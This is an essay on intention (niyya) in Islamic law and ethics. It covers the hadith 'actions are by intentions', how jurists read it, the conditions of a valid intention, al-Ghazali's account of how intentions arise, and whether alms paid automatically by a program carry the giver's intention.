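# Intention (niyya) in Islamic ethics and decisions carried out by machines

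## The hadith on intentions and how Islamic law classifies acts

Niyya, the Arabic word for intention, means in Islamic law and ethics the heart's resolve to do a particular act for a particular end. In worship, that end is the sake of God. Muslim jurists consider niyya in most branches of the law, including when they decide whether a prayer is valid, whether a husband who accidentally says the words of divorce has ended his marriage, and how a court should punish a killing. Most of these discussions go back to one saying of the Prophet Muhammad, that actions go by intentions. Jurists worked out its consequences for people who act in person or through others. Machines that pay, slaughter or choose on somebody's behalf raise the same questions, but there may be nobody who has the act in mind when it happens.

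A hadith is a report of what Muhammad said or did. The hadith on intentions, in the version collected by al-Nasa'i (d. 915), begins: "Actions are only done with intentions, and every man shall have what he intended." Muhammad then gave the example of his followers' migration (hijra) from Mecca to Medina, which counted as a religious act. Some went for God and His Messenger, some for worldly gain and some to marry a woman, and he said that each person's migration was for whatever he had migrated for. They all took the same road, so an onlooker could not tell their intentions apart.

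A popular story identifies the suitor as a man who followed a woman named Umm Qays. Muhammad Husayn Memon, one of the modern commentators whose notes appear under *Hadith 75*, doubts the connection. He cites Ibn Hajar (d. 1449), the best-known commentator on al-Bukhari, who found no evidence in the story that it prompted the saying.

### From 'Umar to al-Bukhari

Al-Bukhari (d. 870) compiled the collection that Sunni Muslims generally rank first, and he opened it with this hadith. His choice is a little odd because the chapter, judging by its heading in HADITH.One's *Mukhtasar Sahih Al-Bukhari*, is about how revelation began. Dawood Raz, another of the commentators in *Hadith 75*, suggests that al-Bukhari wanted to present revelation as the result of a purity of intention that Muhammad had shown since childhood. The opening version also leaves out the traveller who migrates for God.

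Al-Bukhari repeated the hadith six more times, in his chapters on faith, freeing slaves, the Muslims of Medina, marriage, oaths and legal stratagems. He took a legal position by placing it there. Ibn Hajar quotes an earlier scholar, Ibn al-Munayyir, as saying that theorists usually confined the hadith to worship, whereas al-Bukhari also applied it to transactions.

Hadith critics assess a report by the chain of people who passed it on. This chain starts with 'Umar ibn al-Khattab, later the second caliph, who was speaking from the pulpit according to the text at Alim, a hadith database. 'Alqama ibn Waqqas passed the report from him to Muhammad ibn Ibrahim al-Taymi, who passed it to Yahya ibn Sa'id al-Ansari. *The Life of Yahyâ b. Saîd al-Ensârî* (Ertaş, 2025) records that Yahya died in 760 while serving as a judge. There is only one sound line of transmission up to Yahya, but the hadith spread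 very widely after him. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277) wrote that over two hundred people took it from Yahya, but Ibn Hajar searched and could not find a hundred. Both figures come from Islam.wiki's *Commentary on the Forty Hadith of al-Nawawi*, a modern English work, which adds that critics rejected the other chains as defective.

The hadith's narrow early transmission drew objections. Ahmad ibn Hanbal (d. 855) warned that most single-line reports come from liars, though the commentary on Islam.wiki replies that such reports should be checked rather than discarded outright. Some critics claimed that the men in the chain had never heard hadiths from one another, but the commentary cites other reports that show them meeting.

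If 'Umar said this to a congregation from the pulpit, it is harder to explain why only 'Alqama passed it on. Abu Bakr ibn al-'Arabi, a twelfth-century Andalusian judge, defended the hadith by arguing that the Companions in the audience would have protested at a saying they did not recognise, but they may simply have trusted 'Umar.

The modern historian Joseph Schacht (d. 1969) called a transmitter on whom the chains converge a "common link". *The common link theory in hadith* summarises his view that this person created the text and that the names before him in the chain are fictitious. Yahya fits the pattern, which gives some reason to suspect him but does not prove that he invented anything, since chains would also converge on a famous teacher with many students. The answer matters little for the law of intention, because the jurists accepted the words as the Prophet's, and the validity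 of the rules they based on them depends on other arguments.

Shi'i scholars also use the hadith, mostly without citing a chain of transmission, although al-Tusi (d. 1067) gives one in his *Amali*. WikiShia's *Innama l-a'malu bi-n-niyyat* lists their reasons for accepting it, including its fame, its agreement with the Qur'an and with sounder reports, and the confidence with which al-Mufid, al-Saduq and al-Tusi attribute it to the Prophet. Al-Shahid al-Awwal, a fourteenth-century jurist, derived the first of his four fundamental maxims of law from it. Some hadith scholars call it *mutawatir*, meaning that so many people transmitted it at every stage that they could not have colluded. The wording cannot be *mutawatir*, because it has only a single line of transmission before Yahya, but the idea may be, since many other reports express it.

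### The missing word

The Arabic opening, *innama al-a'mal bi'l-niyyat*, has no verb. It literally reads "actions only by intentions", which seems false, since people do things they don't intend, such as knocking over cups or talking in their sleep. Jurists had met the same difficulty in a saying about God lifting mistakes from the Muslim community. Muslims still make mistakes, so the reader has to supply something, perhaps "the sin of". Such an addition is called *taqdir*. Ibn Hajar and the later commentator al-Mubarakfuri collected a list of candidates for the hadith on intentions, including "soundness", "completeness" and "consideration".

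Validity and reward are the two candidates that matter most for the law. An act is valid when it meets its legal conditions and so discharges a duty or takes effect. Reward is merit with God. An act can easily be valid without earning reward. A man who repays a loan with his mind elsewhere has discharged his debt, and the lender cannot ask for the money again, but the man may have earned no reward.

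English translators also have to choose, and they do not always tell the reader. The version on Sunnah.com, *Sahih al-Bukhari 1*, begins "The reward of deeds depends upon the intentions" and does not mark "reward" as an addition. The House of Islam's *Sahih al-Bukhari* puts the word in brackets. Adding the word takes one side of an old dispute, but a reader who knows only the Sunnah.com version would think it was part of the original text.

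Most jurists outside the Hanafi school (one of the four Sunni schools of law) read the hadith as if it included the word "validity". According to the commentary on Islam.wiki, they argue that the hadith, taken literally, denies that an act without intention exists. Since such an act does exist, the reader should take the hadith to deny whatever is closest to existence. For a legal act that is validity, since an invalid prayer, for example, legally counts as no prayer.

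This reading creates a strong presumption that an act of worship without intention is invalid, and anyone who says otherwise must produce evidence. The rule covers ablution, the washing before prayer. *Al-Ihkam*, a modern commentary on legal hadiths, applies it even to an ablution that is merely recommended, on the ground that an act nobody intended is not worship. Those who accept this reading then need exceptions for debts, crime, and the removal of filth from clothing, since a garment that falls in a river comes out clean. In *Hadith 75*, Abdul Sattar al-Hammad takes the hadith to be about validity but immediately adds that it does not protect a murderer or a thief.

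The Hanafis start from those exceptions. They argue that if repayment and cleaning are valid without intention, then adding "validity" makes the hadith too broad, and that a reader who must add a word should add the least that will make the sentence true. They add "completeness" or "reward" instead. On this view, a man who washes without intending to perform ablution may still pray, but God does not reward him for the washing.

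The Hanafi reading also has a difficulty. If the hadith concerns reward alone, it cannot establish that an act without intention is invalid, yet the Hanafis agree that prayer without intention is void. They therefore have to base that rule on the consensus of the jurists or the Qur'anic command to worship God sincerely. Both camps require intention for prayer but not for repaying debts, and they disagree about the cases in between.

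Another group denies that the hadith has a missing word to supply. The modern scholar 'Umar al-Ashqar takes "actions" to mean acts as the law defines them, so the movements of prayer without intention are not a prayer at all. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) thought this reading still supplied a word, and it is hard to see how it differs in practice from the validity reading.

He proposed instead to take the sentence at face value, as covering all deeds, good and bad. Ibn Rajab (d. 1393), whom the commentary on Islam.wiki quotes, traces this view to early authorities such as al-Tabari and explains that the Prophet was stating a fact, that conscious, voluntary acts come about through the doer's intention. The knocked-over cup is then no counterexample, because knocking it over was not a conscious, voluntary act. This reading also includes eating and drinking, which the validity camp has to exclude.

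This reading fits the Arabic best because it adds nothing to the text, but it means the first sentence is no longer a rule. A jurist who wants to know whether an absent-minded ablution counts learns only that some intention moved the man's hands, and must look elsewhere to find out whether it was the right intention.

Much then depends on the second sentence, "every man shall have what he intended". Al-Qurtubi thought it repeated the first for emphasis. Most of the commentators quoted here disagree, on the principle that a new sentence should carry new information. *Summary of the Explanation of the Principles of Rulings* (1992) reports the view of Ibn 'Abd al-Salam (d. 1262) that the first sentence shows which acts count and the second shows what follows from them. This solution is attractive because it accounts for both validity and reward without requiring one missing word to mean both.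 It does not settle the ablution dispute, in which each side had decided its hard cases before interpreting the sentence, and probably no reading of so short a saying could.

### What jurists classify, and whose acts

Jurists judge whether an act is valid, and they also give every act one of five values. An obligatory act earns reward, and omitting it is a sin. A recommended act earns reward, but omitting it is not a sin. A permitted act is neutral. A disliked act is better avoided, but doing it is not a sin. Doing a forbidden act is a sin. Jurists judge validity separately from these values, so a forbidden act can still take legal effect. For example, many jurists hold that a sale during the Friday prayer is a sin but still transfers ownership of the goods.

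Intention can change an act's legal value. Ibn Hajar places legal stratagems, which reach a goal by a concealed but outwardly lawful route, in all five categories depending on their purpose. Using one to defeat someone's right is forbidden. Using one to secure a right is obligatory or recommended, using one to escape harm is recommended or permitted, and using one to get out of a recommended act is disliked. Similarly, eating is neutral but can earn reward when a person eats for a godly end.

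Intention can change an act's classification only within limits. Hafiz Muhammad Ameen, commenting in *Hadith 75*, holds that a bad motive can spoil a good deed but a good motive cannot make an evil deed good. A pious motive also cannot correct an act done in the wrong form. Al-Hammad gives the example of a butcher who, hoping for more reward, recites chapters of the Qur'an over an animal instead of the prescribed words. The meat is unlawful despite his good intention.

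The five values apply to the acts of a responsible agent (*mukallaf*), a sane adult whom God's commands address and who is accountable for obeying them. A small child who misses a prayer has not sinned, because no command to pray was addressed to him. Legal capacity (*ahliyya*) is broader and comes in grades. The lower grade is fitness to hold rights and duties. An infant has this, so he can inherit a house, and his property can be used to pay for a vase he breaks. The higher grade is fitness to perform acts that have legal effect, such as selling the house, which he cannot do until he is older.

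Later jurists condensed the role of intention into a maxim, *al-umur bi-maqasidiha*, "matters are judged by their purposes". *Al-Wajeez fi Iydah Qawaid al-Fiqh al-Kulliyah*, a modern manual of legal maxims, traces the maxim to the hadith on intentions. The maxim is worded more broadly than the hadith. Purpose (*qasd*) means aiming at a result, whether or not the person has God in mind, so the maxim applies well beyond worship. For example, if a man swears not to speak to Zayd but means only in Zayd's house, al-Hammad says he does not break his oath by greeting Zayd in the street.

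Jurists who had reduced the law to four maxims added a fifth, that acts are "judged by their purposes". Its defenders quoted al-Shafi'i (d. 820), founder of another of the Sunni schools, who said that a third of all knowledge falls under the hadith on intentions. Taj al-Din al-Subki (d. 1370) objected that the whole law could be traced to a single principle only through loose derivations, and that clear ones would require more than fifty maxims, perhaps hundreds. His caution is useful because a judge applying the fifth maxim must still decide which purpose counts, at what moment, and for which effect.

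### Alms on a date chosen months earlier

Suppose a man owes the yearly alms (*zakat*), an obligatory payment on wealth that goes mainly to the poor. In winter he works out the sum, picks a family who qualify, and sets a program to send them the money on a date in summer. The money reaches them on that date, when he is asleep and has forgotten the arrangement.

On the validity reading, he has fulfilled his duty only if his winter decision still counts as the intention for the summer payment. If it does not, he still owes his alms even though the family has the money. A Hanafi would take the hadith to concern only his reward, but Hanafis also require intention for alms, so they too must ask whether the winter decision counts. A follower of Ibn Rajab might say that the man's only deed was setting up the program, and that the transfer is the result of that deed.

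Earlier jurists had already dealt with payment through a human proxy. Paul Powers, in *Intent in Islamic Law* (2005), argues that jurists treated intent as part of what defines many acts. He describes alms by proxy as a complex action, in which an intention the giver forms beforehand is fulfilled through the later intentions of the people who carry it out. Yahia (2006), reviewing the book, objected that this labels the case without explaining it. Powers's description does at least help locate the difficulty with automated payment. A human proxy who hands over coins knows what he is doing, but a program supplies no such later intention unless software can have intentions.

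One question is whether something that happens without intention can be a moral act, or whether the summer transfer is only a fortunate event that followed from an earlier moral act. The other is whether a human must supply and own the intention behind every decision that an AI system carries out. The man in this example left the program nothing to decide. If he had instead told it to find a deserving family and set the amount itself, he would still have intended to give alms, but not to give that sum to those people. It would then be an open question whether his general intention was enough.

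## What an intention consists of and what it does to an act

A jurist would check what a valid intention must contain before deciding whether one formed in winter covers alms that a program pays in summer. Three scholars who worked in Egypt wrote about these requirements in detail. Al-Qarafi (d. 1285), who belonged to the Maliki school, one of the four Sunni schools, wrote a short treatise called *The Aspiration to Achieve the Intention*. Al-Suyuti (d. 1505), a Shafi'i, and Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563), a Hanafi, each wrote a book of legal maxims titled *al-Ashbah wa'l-Naza'ir* ("Similarities and Parallels"), and both discuss intention under the maxim on purposes. Al-Shafi'i had said that the hadith on intentions applies in seventy chapters of the law, and al-Suyuti listed them.

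### The conditions of a valid intention

An intention is in the heart, and Ibn Taymiyya reports that scholars agree on this. Speaking therefore does not amount to intending. If a worshipper's tongue slips and he says "afternoon prayer" while meaning the noon prayer, al-Suyuti goes by what he meant. Some jurists still recommend whispering the intention before a prayer to help the worshipper concentrate, and their opponents reply that Muhammad never did so. Part of this dispute comes from a misreading of al-Shafi'i. He remarked that prayer, unlike pilgrimage, begins with speech, by which he meant the takbir, the words "God is greatest" that open the prayer. Some readers thought he meant a spoken intention.

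Some acts need words as well as an intention. According to *Al-Wajeez fi Iydah Qawaid al-Fiqh al-Kulliyah*, a man who silently resolves to make a vow or free a slave has not yet done either. Words without an intention also usually have no effect. Pilgrims recite a formula as they enter the sacred state of pilgrimage (*ihram*). Most jurists hold that someone who recites it without intending to enter that state has not entered it, though under a weak Shafi'i opinion he has.

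The intention must also be present when the act begins. Shafi'is apply this strictly to prayer. According to islam.wiki's *Ahkam al-Salat min Khilal al-Qawa'id al-Fiqhiyya*, they require the worshipper to have the intention at the moment of the takbir, and having had it during his preparations is not enough. Hanafis, Hanbalis and some Malikis are more lenient. Suppose a man intends, while he washes, to pray the noon prayer behind the imam, then walks to the mosque and starts praying without thinking about his intention again. *Al-Wajeez* reports that these jurists accept his prayer because they treat the earlier intention as lasting until he starts, provided he has not replaced it with a different intention or busied himself in between with something unrelated to prayer.

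A fast starts at dawn, when the person may be asleep, and a hadith requires Muslims to form the intention for a Ramadan fast during the night before. Jurists therefore already accept that an act of worship can begin while the worshipper is asleep. This is a useful precedent for alms that a machine sends while the giver sleeps, but an imperfect one, because the gap between intention and act is a few hours rather than several months, and the sleeper is still the one who fasts.

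Jurists also disagree about whether the intention is part of the act or a condition for it. Zolfaghartalab and Khaledian's Persian lecture slides, *Zavabet-e Niyyat*, report that most consider it a part, because it occurs during the act of worship, while a condition comes before it. Two eleventh-century Shafi'is, Abu al-Tayyib and Ibn al-Sabbagh, objected that if the intention were part of the worship, it would need an intention of its own. Al-Rafi'i and al-Nawawi compromised by treating the intention as part of prayer but a condition of fasting. This fits when the intention is formed for each act, but it does not answer the objection for prayer.

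Nobody can intend an act he knows nothing about. For al-Suyuti and Ibn Nujaym, a person who does not know that a prayer is obligatory cannot validly perform it. Ibn Nujaym makes an exception for pilgrimage. Muhammad's cousin 'Ali once entered the sacred state intending whatever Muhammad had intended, and Muhammad accepted this. 'Ali had defined his intention by reference to another person's, which he did not yet know.

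How exactly a person must specify the act depends on the act. Al-Mawardi (d. 1058), another Shafi'i, sorted worship into three groups:

- For purification and pilgrimage, it is enough to intend the act.
- For alms and expiations (penances for certain offences, such as breaking an oath), the person must also intend the act as an obligation, but he need not specify which one.
- For prayer and fasting, he must intend the act, intend it as an obligation and specify which prayer or fast it is.

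Ibn 'Abd al-Salam argued that worshippers must specify which prayer they intend because the prayers serve different purposes, whereas freeing one slave serves the same purpose as freeing another. If the prayers were alike in this way, worshippers would not need to tell them apart. He applied this reasoning to the prayers for Islam's two yearly festivals, which he thought alike in every respect, and after some hesitation decided that a worshipper need not specify which festival he is praying for.

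Al-Mawardi's grouping helps the man who scheduled his alms, since he must intend them as obligatory alms but need not specify which part of his wealth they are for. It does not settle whether he must know who will receive the money or how much they will get, because al-Mawardi was asking only which duty the payer meant to discharge.

The person must also be resolved on the act. A new month depends on a sighting of the moon, so on some nights Muslims do not know whether Ramadan begins the next day. According to al-Suyuti, a man who intends on such a night to fast only if the next day is Ramadan has no valid intention. Al-Suyuti accepts the same conditional intention at the end of the month, because people may presume that Ramadan is continuing until they learn otherwise. Suwaytat's *al-Tashrik fi al-Niyya*, a study of combined intentions, covers this kind of doubt as well as attempts to perform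 two acts of worship at once.

A person must be capable of intention. Infants and the insane are not, because they cannot tell one act from another. For worship the person must normally also be a Muslim, but Zolfaghartalab and Khaledian, in their lectures on *al-Umur bi-Maqasidiha*, give two exceptions. A non-Muslim woman married to a Muslim can validly intend the washing that follows menstruation, since its aim is to make her lawful to her husband. A non-Muslim can also validly pay an expiation if he intends it, because most expiations are payments and the intention serves to identify the payment; the payer need not be drawing near to God. Jurists therefore separated knowing which act one is doing from doing it for God, though the two usually go together in worship. Ad-Durar As-Sunniyyah's *The Jurisprudential Encyclopedia* likewise distinguishes intending the act from intending the One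 for whom it is done, and ranks the second higher.

Finally, nothing may contradict the intention before the act is complete. If a worshipper reciting the opening chapter of the Qur'an in prayer decides to break off and pauses even briefly, the recitation is void on the sounder Shafi'i view, but it remains valid if he never pauses. A traveller may shorten his prayers, but he loses that permission as soon as he resolves to settle where he is.

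An intention alone tends to end a legal status more easily than it starts one. If a merchant decides to keep some of his stock for his own use, that decision ends its trading year, after which he would have owed alms on it. If he decides instead to trade in something he had been keeping for himself, most Shafi'is say nothing changes until he buys or sells. Al-Karabisi, an early member of the school, thought the decision was enough.

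### Telling acts apart

Jurists give intention two functions, and most of these conditions serve one or the other. The first is to distinguish worship from habit. A man who pours water over his face and arms may be performing ablution or cooling down, and a man who eats nothing until sunset may be fasting or ill. The second is to distinguish one act of worship from another. The noon and afternoon prayers have the same movements in the same order, so only the worshipper's intention determines which one he is performing.

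If the purpose of intention is to distinguish one act from another, an act that nobody could mistake for anything else should not need one. Zolfaghartalab and Khaledian state this rule in *Qa'ide-ye Feqhi*, and al-Suyuti applies it to belief in God and to reciting the Qur'an. A harder case is *tayammum*, in which a Muslim who has no water wipes his face and hands with clean earth. People do not do this out of habit or to cool down, yet most jurists require an intention for it. They explain that *tayammum* has different grades and that the intention distinguishes them. This could be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a jurist who needs a distinction to justify requiring an intention can usually find one.

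Intention can also turn an act of worship into something ordinary. Virtual Mosque's *The Significance of Intentions (niyya)*, which retells several of Ibn Nujaym's cases, describes a man who hears good news while praying and says "praise be to God" out of gratitude. Some Hanafis say his words then count as human conversation, which invalidates the prayer, even though the same words are normally part of worship.

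### Five hundred dirhams

Suppose a man owes 500 dirhams in alms. He also owes 500 dirhams to a neighbour who lent him the money and has since become poor enough to qualify for alms. The man hands the neighbour 500 dirhams without a word.

Suppose a man owes 500 dirhams in alms and another 500 to his neighbour, and he hands the neighbour 500 dirhams. If he means the money as alms, he has discharged his duty to God but still owes his neighbour 500. If he means to repay the loan, he has settled the debt but still owes the alms. If he means it as a gift, he still owes all 1,000. An onlooker would see the same thing each time. He also cannot decide, once the neighbour has spent the money, that the gift was alms, because by then the act is over.

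Al-Qarafi discusses a close parallel. A debtor owes the same creditor two debts and has left a pledge, such as a piece of jewellery, as security for one of them. He pays enough to cover either. Al-Qarafi says that the payment could clear either debt and clears whichever one he intends. If he intends the secured debt, he is in fact entitled to have the pledge back, but not in a court's judgment, because the judge cannot see what he intended. The same limit would apply in the street, where the neighbour might sincerely say that he took the money as a gift.

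In *The Aspiration to Achieve the Intention*, al-Qarafi extends the idea well beyond worship. If a man with two wives named 'Amra says "'Amra is divorced", he divorces the one he has in mind. When a ruler flogs an offender who is liable to both a fixed and a discretionary penalty, the ruler's intention decides which one he has carried out. Someone who buys goods for another person must intend to buy for him, since people normally buy for themselves.

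In all these cases the outward act could have more than one legal effect, and the intention determines which one it has. This account is clearer than the usual list of two functions because it also explains their limits. An intention cannot give an act an effect that the act could not already have. A man cannot repay a debt to his brother by handing money to his neighbour, however sincerely he means to.

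### Al-Ghazali on how an intention arises

In the thirty-seventh book of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazali (1058–1111), a jurist and Sufi (a Muslim mystic), discusses where an intention comes from. Mian (2022) notes in *Agents of Grace* that al-Ghazali uses *niyya*, *irada* (desire) and *qasd* interchangeably, so his concept of intention is broader than the jurists' and applies to running from an animal as well as to prayer.

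On his account, a person acts voluntarily only if he knows of something that would benefit or harm him, feels an inclination towards it or away from it, and has the bodily power to act on that inclination. *Will, intention and Truthfulness*, a loose English version of the chapter, gives the example of a man who sees a tiger. His knowledge of the danger rouses a desire to flee, and the desire moves his legs. Knowledge and desire are not always enough, since some people know that food is good for them and want it but are too weak to eat.

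The intention is the inclination in the middle. Mian translates al-Ghazali's definition as "the soul's springing forth, direction, and inclination" towards what it sees as its purpose. Knowledge can create an inclination. Nobody naturally likes a bitter syrup, but a patient who learns that it will cure him may come to want it. Knowledge does not always have this effect, and Mian points out that a person can be convinced that an affair is wrong and will harm him and still want it.

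Al-Ghazali denies that saying or thinking "I intend" produces an intention, because an intention is an inclination, and a person cannot summon an inclination by will alone, even after choosing the right motive. The words are false unless the inclination is already there. In his examples, a man who has just eaten a large meal cannot make himself hungry by announcing that he wants food, and a husband who sleeps with his wife only out of desire cannot make himself want a child by telling himself that he is doing it to have one.

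Al-Ghazali supports this with stories about early Muslims. Ibn Sirin did not pray at the funeral of Hasan al-Basri, the most famous preacher of his day, because the intention had not come to him. When people asked the scholar Tawus to pray for them, he said he would when he had the intention. Al-Ghazali describes an intention as something that flows into the heart from God, sometimes easily and sometimes with difficulty. Mian concludes that divine grace is a fourth requirement for action, after knowledge, desire and power. Al-Ghazali's formal list has only those three, so the fourth is Mian's interpretation, but it fits the stories.

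A person can still change an inclination indirectly, by learning more about the act and its value and by repeatedly doing things that gradually change what he wants. Someone who mostly thinks about religion will find good intentions easy to form, while someone absorbed in worldly affairs may struggle to form one even for his obligatory prayers.

But Islamic law requires an intention for each of the five daily prayers, and a Muslim cannot skip the noon prayer just because he feels no inclination to pray. Ibn Sirin could stay away from the funeral because the duty to pray for the dead falls on the community, and others could fulfil it. Al-Muhasibi (d. 857), an earlier Sufi, said that *niyya* can mean resolving to do a particular act or doing it out of a desire for something. The Egyptian scholar Muhammad 'Abdullah Draz (d. 1958) described these as what a person intends and why he intends it.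 A worshipper can resolve to pray the noon prayer whenever he chooses, but he cannot produce a longing for God in the same way.

Most of the jurists' conditions concern what a person intends, while al-Ghazali writes mainly about why they intend it. Mian thinks al-Ghazali would reject such a sharp division. Mian may be right, but without the division, al-Ghazali's psychology would make a great many ordinary prayers invalid, and al-Ghazali, himself a Shafi'i jurist, does not claim that they are.

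He also valued intention above the deed, and cited a hadith that a believer's intention is better than his action. The hadith is not strong, since *Al-Wajeez* grades one version as weak and notes an unknown transmitter in another, but his argument does not depend on it. He thought that the point of bodily worship was to change the heart. People bow in prayer to become humble, and a man who strokes an orphan's head out of kindness becomes kinder by doing it. The same touch does not change his heart if he is thinking about something else.

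This raises a question about habit, since a person who prays every day may stop noticing what he is doing. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood, who studied women in Cairo's mosque movement in the 1990s, argued that they repeated acts of piety until virtue no longer needed deliberation. Mian draws on al-Ghazali to argue against her that a pious person has to keep examining his motives. The chapter gives both views some support. It recommends making good works habitual and calls habit second nature, but it also tells readers to examine their intention in everything they do.

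### Sins, acts of obedience and permitted acts

Al-Ghazali divides acts into three classes according to what an intention can do for them.

Al-Ghazali holds that a good intention does not make a sin good. His examples include slandering one person to please another, giving a beggar someone else's food, and building a mosque with unlawfully acquired money. He also describes a man who gives a highway robber a sword and a horse, and explains that he wanted to be generous and to equip a fighter for God's cause. Al-Ghazali says that the jurists unanimously forbid this gift, even though generosity is a virtue and Muhammad promised a reward to those who equip soldiers. Ignorance of the rule does not excuse the giver either, because al-Ghazali holds that every Muslim has a duty to learn.

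Acts of obedience earn no reward without an intention, and a person who prays to impress others commits a sin by praying. An act done with several good intentions earns a separate reward for each. Someone sitting in a mosque, for example, can intend to wait for the next prayer, keep out of trouble, remember God and learn from the pious people there.

Al-Ghazali says that a man's worship is no longer purely for God if he also has a worldly motive, such as fasting partly to improve his health or going on pilgrimage partly because the journey will do him good. *Will, intention and Truthfulness* tells the story of a man on his way to holy war who bought a bag from a fellow traveller because he hoped to resell it at a profit. That night he dreamed that two figures from heaven were writing down the names of the fighters, and that they listed him as a merchant. When he wept and protested, they agreed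 to write that he had set out to fight and had bought a bag for profit on the way.

Intention can make a permitted act good or bad. Wearing perfume is neutral in itself, but al-Ghazali quotes a report that someone who wears it for God will smell sweeter than musk at the resurrection, and that someone who wears it for any other reason will smell worse than a carcass. The report seems to leave no neutral ground, since a man who wears scent because he likes it is not wearing it for God. But jurists do keep a neutral category, so the report may be better read as a warning to people who show off.

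These classes work well when an act's class is clear before anyone asks about the intention, but often it is not. In one of Ibn Nujaym's cases, retold by Virtual Mosque, a man picks up someone else's lost property. If he means to return it, he earns a reward, and if he means to keep it, he has sinned in much the same way as a thief. In another case, two Muslims have not spoken for more than three days, which is forbidden if one is shunning the other and neutral if they simply have not met.

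Al-Ghazali would need to know what a man meant to do when he picked up lost property before calling the act a sin that no good intention can excuse or a permitted act spoiled by a bad intention. Giving a sword to a robber is different because the giver knows who is getting it and what he is likely to do with it, and the giver's hopes do not change that. The rule that a good intention cannot redeem a sin is therefore most useful where the wrong lies in something other than the intention, such as harm to a third person or the use of someone else's property.

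## Acts that are valid without an intention

Abu Hanifa (d. 767), founder of the Hanafi school, held that ablution is valid without an intention. If a man jumps into a river to cool off, the water covers his face, arms, head and feet, the parts that the Qur'an (5:6) tells Muslims to wash or wipe before prayer. Abu Hanifa would let him pray without washing again. Malik and al-Shafi'i would require him to wash again with the intention of purifying himself. Shi'i jurists also require an intention for ablution, directed to God, according to WikiShia.

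### Ablution with water and with dust

Renascence Foundation's *Intention for Ablution* quotes the Andalusian judge and philosopher Ibn Rushd (Averroes, d. 1198) on the cause of the dispute. He counts the ninth-century jurists Abu Thawr and Dawud on the side of Malik and al-Shafi'i, and Sufyan al-Thawri on the side of Abu Hanifa. He thinks the jurists disagree because ablution resembles two kinds of worship. Muslims perform one kind, which includes prayer, only to please God, and cannot work out a reason for its details. The other has a purpose they can understand, as washing off dirt does.

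This explains why Hanafis do require an intention for *tayammum*, the wiping with earth. Rubbing earth on the face doesn't clean it, so a person can only be doing it out of obedience. Hanafis also argue from the wording of the Qur'an, which tells people without water, "betake yourselves to pure earth". The Arabic verb means to aim for something, and the command to wash with water has no such verb.

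Cleanliness cannot be the whole purpose of ablution, however, because a man who breaks wind has to repeat it even though his face and arms are as clean as before. Hanafis can answer that water cleans by its nature, whatever God's reason for choosing those parts of the body, whereas earth purifies only because God has said so.

Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), a literalist from Cordoba, wrote a hostile reply to the Hanafis, which Renascence Foundation translates and endorses. The Hanafis said that a man who wets the right parts of his body has done what God ordered. Ibn Hazm answered that the verse begins "when you stand for the prayer", so God ordered people to wash for the sake of prayer, and a man who washes only to cool off has not obeyed.

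The Hanafis also argued by analogy that if filth comes off without an intention, ritual impurity should too. Ibn Hazm rejected all reasoning by analogy, and he thought this one failed even by Hanafi standards. *Tayammum* is the substitute for ablution and so resembles it more closely than washing clothes does, and Hanafis already compare the two when they extend the wiping of the arms to the elbows. A Hanafi would have to reply that the comparison holds for how far to wipe but not for what the person must intend, and the difference between water and earth gives some reason for that distinction.

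Some of Ibn Hazm's opponents objected that the intention would itself need an intention. He replied that this objection would apply equally to prayer and *tayammum*, for which they did require an intention.

Ibn Hazm also reports a disagreement between Abu Hanifa's two leading pupils. A man who must wash his whole body after sex goes into a well to fetch a bucket and is immersed. Muhammad ibn al-Hasan said that this purified him, and Abu Yusuf said that it did not. Ibn Hazm treats the disagreement as a sign of confusion, but he does not give Abu Yusuf's reason, which may have had nothing to do with intention. Al-Hasan ibn Hayy, an eighth-century jurist, treated water and earth alike, requiring no intention for purification with either.

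The majority can also point to an early gloss in the hadith collection of Abu Dawud (d. 889), which Hadith Unlocked reproduces. Muhammad said that a person who does not mention God's name over his ablution has not performed one. According to the gloss, he meant someone who washes without intending to prepare for prayer. This is an interpretation, since the saying is about mentioning God's name, which a person can do without intending to purify himself.

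### Acts that achieve their purpose by being done

Jurists associate al-Qarafi with a rule that extends Ibn Rushd's contrast well beyond washing. Under this rule, an act needs no intention if its outward performance achieves its purpose. Repaying a debt is one such act, since its purpose is achieved once the creditor has his money back. Prayer does need an intention, because its purpose is to worship God, and a man who goes through the movements for exercise has not done that.

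Removing filth is the simplest case. Muslims must pray in clean clothes, and islam.wiki gives the example of someone who puts a stained shirt in a washing machine without thinking about the stain. If the filth comes out, he may pray in the shirt. In *The Aspiration to Achieve the Intention*, al-Qarafi says that a thing is impure because people find it repugnant, and pure when this cause is absent. This helps to explain why the shirt needs no intention, since removing the stain removes the cause of impurity. Malikis likewise require no intention when a man washes himself after using the lavatory, though they require one for ablution.

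Ibn Hazm only partly agreed. He thought that where God had prescribed a particular way of removing some kind of filth, people had to follow it and intend to do so. For kinds of filth with no prescribed method, they only had to make sure that there was none on their bodies, clothes or the place where they prayed.

*On Actions Are According To Their Intention*, a commentary on the hadith, lists eating, dressing, and returning deposits and stolen property among the acts that need no intention. Returning a deposit is a duty, unlike eating, which a person may choose to do or not, so an act can be obligatory without needing an intention.

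The law is strict about the outward act rather than the intention. The Majalla, the civil code that Ottoman jurists began to compile in the late 1860s, mostly from Hanafi law, has detailed rules for returning something taken wrongfully. The person who took it has returned it once he puts it where the owner can take it, even if the owner leaves it there. The owner may refuse to accept it in a dangerous place. If the owner is a child, the return counts only if the child understands enough to look after the thing. The rules do not mention what the person returning it was thinking.

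A debtor who hands over the money absent-mindedly has repaid his loan, but the man with the 500 dirhams still owed his neighbour if he meant the money as a gift. A debtor therefore need not be thinking of God, or even of the debt, but he must not have meant the money for some other purpose. Al-Qarafi's rule works best when the outward act can be understood in only one way.

A husband who pays for his family's food and rent out of habit, or because a judge has ordered him to, has discharged his duty to maintain them. But he may not earn a reward for it, because reward depends on intention. Ibn Nujaym opens his book of legal maxims with the rule "no reward except by intention", and Muhammad told his companion Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas that God would reward him for anything he spent for God's sake, even the food he put in his wife's mouth.

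Alms are harder to fit under al-Qarafi's rule. All four Sunni schools require an intention for them, even though the money helps a poor family whatever the giver was thinking, and relieving poverty is a purpose anyone can understand. A defender of the rule can say that alms are also meant to be an offering to God and to make the giver less attached to his wealth. That is probably right, but it means that a jurist must know the whole purpose of an act before he can apply the rule. The rule therefore cannot settle the dispute over ablution, because jurists disagree about what ablution is for.

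### Devotional and non-devotional duties in Shi'i law

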